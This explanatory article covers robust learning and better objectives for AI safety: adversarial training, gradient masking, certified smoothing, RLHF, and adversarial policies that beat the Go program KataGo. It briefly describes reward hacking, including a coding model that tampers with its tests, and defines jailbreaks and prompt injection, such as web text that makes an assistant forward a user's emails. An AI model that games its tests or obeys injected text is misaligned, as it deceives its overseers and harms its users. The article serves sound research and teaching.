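# Robust learning algorithms and better objective functions for safer AI

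## What training optimises and three ways it can fail

Robust learning algorithms and better objective functions are two groups of methods for making machine learning systems safer by changing their training. Training adjusts the numbers inside a system, called parameters, to raise or lower a measured quantity called the objective function. A robust learning algorithm changes which examples or situations enter the calculation, or how much each counts, so that the system keeps working when someone tampers with its inputs or conditions change. A better objective function changes the quantity itself, which is often only a stand-in for what the designers want. Researchers have tried these methods on image classifiers, game-playing programs, robots and chatbots, and by 2026 on language model agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, reading web pages and sending messages.

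### Average loss, and what it hides

Take a neural network that names road signs in photographs. Someone has supplied the right name for each training photograph, and a formula, the loss function, turns the network's answer into a number: close to zero if the right name got a high probability, large if it got a low one. Training works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of photographs. With $n$ examples, inputs $x_i$, right answers $y_i$, a network $h$ and a loss $\ell$, the objective is the average

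$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. It works well when the training examples resemble the inputs the system will receive later. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways this resemblance can fail. A finite sample leaves whole regions of possible inputs empty, people label some examples wrongly, and the conditions of use differ from those of training, either by accident or because an attacker changes them.

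The averaging also causes a problem. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of odd stop signs (tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel) and of stop signs that a driver should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows an odd sign, and we compare two networks by their error rates.

| | Ordinary signs (99.9%) | Odd signs (0.1%) | Average error |
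|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.0% | 100% | 1.10% |
| Network B | 1.2% | 10% | 1.21% |

Network A gets every odd sign wrong but still has the lower average error (0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 100% ≈ 1.10%, compared with 0.999 × 1.2% + 0.001 × 10% ≈ 1.21%). Training that minimises average error will therefore favour A, and so will a buyer who looks only at the average.

The table also shows that B does slightly worse on ordinary signs, and this trade-off doesn't depend on the invented numbers. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) contains a short proof that if a network has the lowest possible average loss, any alternative with different group losses must do worse on at least one group. Otherwise the alternative would do no worse on any group and better on at least one, so its average loss would be even lower, which is a contradiction. The proof compares networks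 within one fixed set of candidates, so more data or a larger network may still improve results for every group at once. With the data and network size fixed, improving the lowest-average network's results on a rare group means accepting worse results on some other group.

Testing may not reveal the problem either. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that developers might test a system on thousands or millions of inputs before release, while its users may supply billions. If one input in ten million triggers a disastrous answer, a test on a million random inputs will miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a billion uses will produce about a hundred disastrous answers.

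### Reward over a sequence of actions

Many tasks have no right answer for each step. Reinforcement learning handles them by scoring the results of the system's actions with a number called the reward. The system is called an agent, and the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random. Over many attempts, training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

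Formally, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An important difference from the road-sign network is that the policy's own actions help determine which states come next, so a strange policy can end up in states that nobody had in mind when writing the reward. The reward can also omit things. Nothing in the thermostat's reward counts electricity, so a wasteful policy scores as well as a thrifty one if both keep the room warm.

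### Learning from human feedback

Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a good summary or a clean table, but people can usually recognise the better of two attempts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) relied on this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced a three-step training method for simulated robots and Atari video games.

1. **Comparisons.** People watch two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one.
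2. **Reward model.** A second network learns to give each clip a score that accounts for those choices. If the clips score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%.
3. **Policy training.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score.

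People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. Most of the tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which a reward would be hard to write by hand.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They first fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. This set contained about 13,000 prompts with example answers, many of them written by hired contractors. They then followed the three steps, collecting comparisons on 33,000 prompts and training the policy on 31,000. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original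 GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Policy training of this kind usually includes a brake. Developers subtract from the reward a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

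Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy it started from. The KL term is zero when the two policies give identical probabilities and large when $\pi$ often produces text that is very unlikely under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. By 2026 human feedback was one of several stages in the training recipes that Lambert describes. Developers also train on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

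### Three failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did much to establish the idea of treating such failures as ordinary research problems. Olah described most earlier discussion as hypothetical and speculative when he announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). The paper lists five problems open to experiment and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, game its reward, do badly where people can rarely check its work, put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out strategies, or carry habits from an office onto a factory floor. These are all accidents, and the paper says little about deliberate attackers. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly included attackers in an agenda with four parts: robustness to rare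 events and adversaries, monitoring, alignment of objectives with human values, and the use of machine learning to protect the surroundings of AI systems, for instance against cyberattacks.

The three failures that matter here come from these agendas. The first is manipulated inputs, where someone alters what the system receives to make it go wrong. A person who wants to upload a copyrighted picture can rotate it so that the website's detector no longer matches it. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the change need not be subtle, since the attacker only has to get past the detector. With language models, the manipulation is often plain text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection is text, either in material the model reads or from a party with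 less authority, that makes the model disobey those it should obey. The victim is often the user, as when a line on a web page makes an assistant forward its user's emails to a stranger.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data or conditions of training and those of use, and it can happen without an attacker. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly in a noisy street, and often reports high confidence in its wrong transcripts. Several members of the 2016 team had seen this happen. Much of the danger comes from that confidence, because a system that flagged low confidence could hand over to a person. Amodei and colleagues therefore want systems to perform well most of the time under new conditions, and to give a warning when they perform badly.

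Training can also fail because the reward measures the wrong thing. Training optimises a proxy reward, which is a measurable stand-in for the true reward, what the designers want. For example, an office manager might notice that cleaner offices use more bleach and reward a cleaning robot for the amount of bleach it uses. The robot could then score very well by pouring bleach down the drain. Scoring highly on the proxy in a way that fails the intended task is called reward hacking. A more recent example is a coding model that tampers with its tests instead of fixing the program.

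The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. People usually quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own version, which Lambert reproduces, says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". This older wording is arguably more useful because it identifies pressure as the cause. Bleach use tracked cleanliness until someone rewarded it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the same pattern in language models, where a higher proxy reward goes with better answers early in training, but the link breaks once strong optimisation reaches kinds of answer that were rare in the evaluator's training data. They find a weakness in every common source of reward. Human preferences lose detail when a reward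 model reduces them to one number, AI judges pass on their own biases, and automatic checks of a final answer ignore how the model reached it.

Optimising a bad proxy is different from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Testing on new examples reveals overfitting. With a bad proxy, the score can keep rising even on new examples while the true reward falls, so a test that uses the same proxy won't reveal the problem.

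### Two families of remedy

Robust learning algorithms keep the same goal but change which inputs count and by how much. Hanselle and colleagues sort them by three choices: which data to start from (the original examples or an enriched set), how far hypothetical alternatives may differ from those data, and whether to prepare for the best or the worst alternative within that distance. Adversarial training, for example, searches within stated limits for inputs that make the current model fail, and trains on those. Another option is to average the loss over only the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) points out that this reduces the effective sample size, since only about 500 of 10,000 training records then carry information about the objective. When Hanselle and colleagues tested robust methods on image classification and reward models, the best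 choice varied with the task, the measure of success and the data used for tuning, and a well-chosen combination often beat the best single method.

The other family changes what earns reward. It includes learning from human comparisons, penalties for side effects, rewards for individual steps instead of final results, and agents that treat the true reward as uncertain. Amodei and colleagues proposed several such changes and acknowledged their limits. For example, capping the maximum reward rules out strategies that chase a tiny chance of an enormous reward, but it doesn't stop a robot rewarded for seeing no mess from shutting its eyes.

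The families overlap. For a linear predictor with squared loss, Hanselle and colleagues show that training on inputs with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is equivalent to adding the penalty $\sigma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ to the ordinary objective, where $\beta$ holds the predictor's weights, so changing the inputs also changes the objective. The more important overlap is robust training of reward models. A policy trained to score highly will tend to find the reward model's errors, much as an attacker would, so Hendrycks and colleagues argue that learned rewards must withstand adversarial inputs.

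### How to judge the evidence

A claim that a method works depends heavily on the test behind it, and four things are worth checking.

It matters who designed the test, because developers who attack their own defence may not try very hard, or may overlook the same weaknesses they missed when building it. It also matters who the human judges are. Ouyang and colleagues state that their method fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

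A defence that stops a fixed list of old attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat that particular defence. Any result also depends on a threat model, the stated limits on what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. An attacker who can inspect the network's parameters has a large advantage over one who can only send it queries. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which should specify the number of attempts it covers, because an attack that works on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

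It also matters whether the test conditions were held out of training. Ouyang and colleagues tested their model on prompts from users whose data was kept out of training, and also recruited judges who had produced none of the training data. These judges preferred the new model at about the same rate as the contractors who had produced that data. A stricter check for rewards is to measure the true reward separately. Christiano and colleagues could do this because their games and robot tasks came with a built-in score, which they hid from the agent during training and used to grade it.

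Finally, making a model safer can worsen its ordinary performance. After training on human feedback, GPT-3 did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing some of the original kind of training text back in, without making the contractors like the answers any less. A defence can also look perfect simply because the model refuses every request, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of how well the system still does its normal work.

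## Image classifiers trained on worst-case inputs

Researchers have studied manipulated inputs longest in image classification, and the results are unusually easy to compare because most use the same photographs and threat model. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The attacker can inspect the network and change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers under attack, lists an ordinary network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images when they are unaltered and 0.0% under attack.

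An altered picture like this is an adversarial example, an input that looks the same to a person as the original but makes the model give a wrong answer. ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any single value, here 8/255, or about 3% of the scale.

### Why tiny changes add up

Even a classifier much simpler than a neural network has this problem. Say it multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose one cat picture gets a total of 0.25, which is its margin.

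An attacker with ε = 0.03 lowers each value that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change takes only 0.0003 off the total, but there are 1,000 of them and they all push the same way. The total falls by 0.3, to −0.05, and the answer flips. In general the attacker can remove

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

from the margin. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.01. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against someone who knows its weights.

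*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like this sum. The paper turned the argument into an attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, instead of each parameter as in training, and then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

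$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. One type of network misclassified 89.4% of the pictures made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The attack works, but the explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how far real networks depart from a straight-line response between a picture and its adversarial version. They departed more in the attack's direction than in random directions, which is the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The sum above explains well how small changes accumulate, but it is a poor description of how a deep network responds between the two pictures.

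### The attack inside the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what a robust classifier should achieve and trained for that directly. Instead of the average loss on the pictures as they are, they minimise the average of the largest loss an attacker could cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

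The change $\delta$ has one entry per pixel value, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$ means that no entry exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Min-max problems like this date back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. Worst-group training, a related method, takes the maximum over groups of examples instead of over versions of one example.

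For the simple classifier above, the inner maximum is exactly the loss at a margin reduced by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$, so training favors small weights. Neural networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues search for the worst change with projected gradient descent, which repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps. Their training loop on CIFAR-10 runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of pictures and shift each one to a random starting point within 8 units of the original.
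2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move every value by 2 units in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has ended up more than 8 units from the original, put it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times.
5. Update the network's parameters to lower the loss on the resulting pictures, keeping the original labels.

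The next batch needs a new search because the parameters have changed, and an altered picture that fooled the old network may not fool the new one.

Step 5 might not make progress on the min-max problem, since lowering the loss at one bad point could raise it at another. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, the gradient at the true worst point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss when the functions are smooth. But the networks aren't smooth everywhere, and the search finds only an approximate worst point. Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the worst-case loss still fell steadily in training.

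They also checked whether the search was missing much worse inputs. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and it reached many different endpoints, but all had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network trained this way would resist any attack that relies on gradients. Because this evidence comes from repeated search, an isolated bad point could still exist.

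Robustness depends heavily on the quality of the search used in training. When trained only on the one-step attack with a large ε, the network learned to handle the narrow range of pictures that attack produces but had no resistance to the longer search. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network trained on one-step examples that was about 94% accurate against the one-step attack but less than 2% accurate against stronger ones. The network's size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks with the full search, the networks gave the same answer for every picture.

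### From 44% to 74%

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step search, and 45.8% under a twenty-step search. A single robustness figure can be misleading, since accuracy here varied by about ten points depending on the attack's strength.

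RobustBench deals with this by running the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every entry, and it records a lower accuracy if anyone finds a better attack. The table lists some landmark results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with the best-known attacked accuracy in the last column.

| Year | Main ingredients | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
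| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A much larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures, a still larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Most of the gain came from more data and bigger networks, while the basic training loop stayed the same. More data helps so much partly because worst-case training overfits badly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows a run in which accuracy on attacked test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell significantly as training continued.

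Accuracy under attack is much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best RobustBench entry at the same ε classifies 75.22% of unaltered pictures correctly and 42.66% under attack.

### How far more scale could go

The 2024 record comes from a study of whether scale alone could finish the job. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

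$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, and $E$ is what remains. Further terms account for the quality of the generated pictures. Even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy under attack. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$.

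To explain why the limit is about 90% and not 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues had three people label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. The three got about 64% right. Assuming people would also correctly label every picture the network got right, human accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the curve's limit. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were judged invalid because the altered picture no longer showed its labelled class. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

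This is a good reason to doubt that 100% is the right target at ε = 8/255. But the match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. All three people belonged to the research team. The attack targeted the network rather than them, so 90.46% doesn't measure how people would do against attacks on human vision. The formula also extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude of computation.

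The network still held the CIFAR-10 record in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, under random noise, masks, style changes and other alterations that need no access to the model. Ten times as much data reduced the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on far more. These alterations are milder than attacks found by gradient search, but the slow gains from scale resemble those that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

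### Defences that only hid their gradients

Researchers have reported better results for many other defences than for adversarial training, but most of those results were wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker who can see the whole network. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the attack limits stated for each defence.

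This failure is called gradient masking. The vulnerable pictures still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient can't find them. Athalye and colleagues found three causes, and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans up the picture before classification. Since the cleaned picture is close to the original, the attacker runs the filter normally but computes the gradient as if it weren't there.
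- Others add randomness, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next. The attacker averages over many runs.
- Others pass the picture through a long chain of computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables to avoid the chain.

A few easy checks can reveal a faulty test. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats a longer search, if an attacker without access to the network does better than one with access, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses. An attack with no limit on ε should always succeed, since it can turn every picture into the same grey square.

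Mądry and colleagues' method was one of the two that didn't rely on masking. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack and did not overturn its claims. It probably survived mainly because it adds no separate component for an attacker to work around. Each training step runs a new gradient search against the network, and masking lowers the loss only if it stops that search. If the search is too weak, as in one-step training, the network can lower its loss by handling only that attack. Later results support this explanation. Under AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, the method's accuracy is 44.04%, less than two points below the figure in the original paper.

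*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) still names masking as the most common reason for incorrect robustness claims. A recent case is *MeanSparse* (2024), ranked near the top of RobustBench, which blocks small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. Adding it to the record network seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that approximated the gradient through the blocking step lowered accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the addition. An earlier version fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% its underlying network had scored.

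*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a randomised network trained without adversarial training. The test averaged the gradient over 20 random runs, which is the right kind of attack for such a defence. But the 73.71% record comes from a different test, and averaging over too few runs has misled people about randomised defences before. If the result holds up against attacks designed specifically for this network, the method would be the first serious rival to adversarial training on this benchmark.

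Finding these attacks has so far been skilled manual work. *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI agents could do it. The strongest agent of early 2025 broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. Agents have improved a lot since then, so defences will probably face much more thorough testing than they did in 2018.

### What it costs, and what it covers

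The most common objection is that robust networks do worse on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered pictures averaged 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.47 points. Even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models were 5.85 points behind the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%. Bunzel had no figure for the exact design of about half the models and used a similar one instead, but leaving those models out barely changes the CIFAR-10 gap.

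Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is avoidable. Some argue on theoretical grounds that it is inherent, while others attribute it to a poor definition of robustness. In practice the gap has shrunk, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Using the figures in the table, and counting every error as equally bad, the 2018 network beats the ordinary one only if more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. For the 2024 network the break-even point is about 1.5%, or about 7% when compared with the 99.5% classifier, assuming the latter also fails completely under attack. Attacks might easily reach such rates in a spam filter or an upload detector, but not in a photo album.

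Another complaint is that this training takes too much computation. With a ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much as usual, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, and larger networks and datasets multiply that. Better planning helps. They matched the robustness of the previous record with 20% less training computation, and with the same computation as that record they got almost a point more from a network less than a third of the size. Faster searches also help. One method from 2020 reaches 43.21% on RobustBench, about the same as Mądry and colleagues. But with one-step training, robustness can collapse suddenly, and accuracy on unaltered pictures doesn't reveal it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that plain one-step training at ε = 16/255 produced a network with 74.61% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.00% under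 AutoAttack. The paper's modified version avoids the collapse and gets 58.43% and 25.89% respectively.

The hardest objection to answer is that training protects against the changes included in its search, and much less against others. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and saw its accuracy drop sharply soon after ε passed its training value, although the network kept good resistance when they measured distance differently. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of perturbation and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that adversarial fine-tuning helped with structural changes but not colour changes. An attacker who rotates a copyrighted picture to get it past a detector, as in the earlier example, isn't limited by ε.

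The min-max objective works with any set of allowed changes, so one can add rotations, colour changes and whatever else seems likely. But someone has to think of the changes first, and the search for worst-case inputs has to cover them all. The method has the same difficulty with Go programs and language models, where the attacker chooses moves or words instead of pixel values.

### A proof by voting under noise

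Adversarial training gives evidence that particular attacks fail, but no guarantee that other attacks will. Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) run any classifier on many copies of a picture, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and return the most frequent answer.

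Suppose the classifier answers "cat" on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. The majority answer then stays "cat" for every altered picture within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% vote gives 1.16. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to change one value across its full range, or a thousand values by about 8 units out of 255 each.

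The proof considers the worst case consistent with the vote. When the attacker moves the picture by a distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that give "cat" a share $p$ at the original picture, the one with the lowest share after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its new share is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half exactly as long as $d$ is less than $R$. The proof requires no assumptions about the network's design, so it applies to networks far too large for other proof methods. Cohen and colleagues also show that the vote alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

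The guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. These are their results on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, with the best σ for each radius.

| Radius | Provably correct within the radius | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but destroys detail, so accuracy falls. The true share $p$ is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet and leaves at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. An answer without a certificate needs only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system declines to answer for 12% of pictures. An attacker can also push the vote close to a tie, which makes the system decline much more often.

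Later work has reduced these drawbacks. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a publicly available image generator to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier, so neither network needs special training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) refines this approach and reports provable accuracy on ImageNet of 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, so the certificate presumably depends on how accurate that approximation is.

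The certified radii are still small compared with the threat model used in adversarial training. A standard ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. An attacker who changes each value by 4/255, half of the CIFAR-10 limit, moves the picture a distance of about 6, twice the largest radius in the table. The certificate also covers only changes measured by this distance, so it doesn't cover a rotated picture. The subtitle of *Position* (2025), "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", is a fair summary of the gap.

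## Go programs trained against opponents that exploit them

The rules of the board game Go fix what an attacker can do, so a defender doesn't have to guess which alterations to train on, as the defender of an image classifier does. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because it looked like one of the easiest places to build a robust system. An attacker has at most 362 choices per turn. Every opponent is already trying to win, so in principle playing well doesn't conflict with resisting attack the way accuracy and robustness seem to in image classifiers.

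The programs are also far stronger than people, who can no longer compete with the best of them on even terms. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match between Shin, the world's strongest professional, and KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu. Shin won 2–1 with a two-stone head start and extra time.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a list of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then looks ahead through those moves and the likely replies, and picks a better move than the network alone would. The number of visits measures how much the program searches before each move. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game.

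Self-play resembles the min-max objective because each side learns to exploit the other's weaknesses. Idealised versions provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, however, the program plays only against copies of itself, which have the same blind spots.

### An opponent that wins without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy to make one particular opponent, the Go program KataGo, play badly. The policy could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters. KataGo was frozen, so it did not learn from the games.

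The attacker started from random parameters. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When the attacker's search looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies. A beginner would lose every game against a superhuman program and learn slowly, so Wang and colleagues began with early versions from KataGo's published training history. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

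The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

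They repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker that used a different trick, the cyclic attack. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take KataGo over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a data-centre chip from 2017). That was about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo by the original estimate, and 10% by a later one from Tseng and colleagues.

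The same attacker loses to human amateurs. This is good evidence that it found a specific weakness, since a generally stronger player would beat the amateurs too. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

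Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty.

In the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, leaving it squeezed between the outer stones and the small group. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, and an amateur would almost always do so. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures it, which usually decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

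The ring shape seems to cause the error. *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, reports that the misjudgement goes away if someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the small group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed only by the stone completing a ring, and found a clear difference in a few of the network's internal signals at its 26th layer but not before. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu theorizes that the network learned to count liberties in a way that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for loops.

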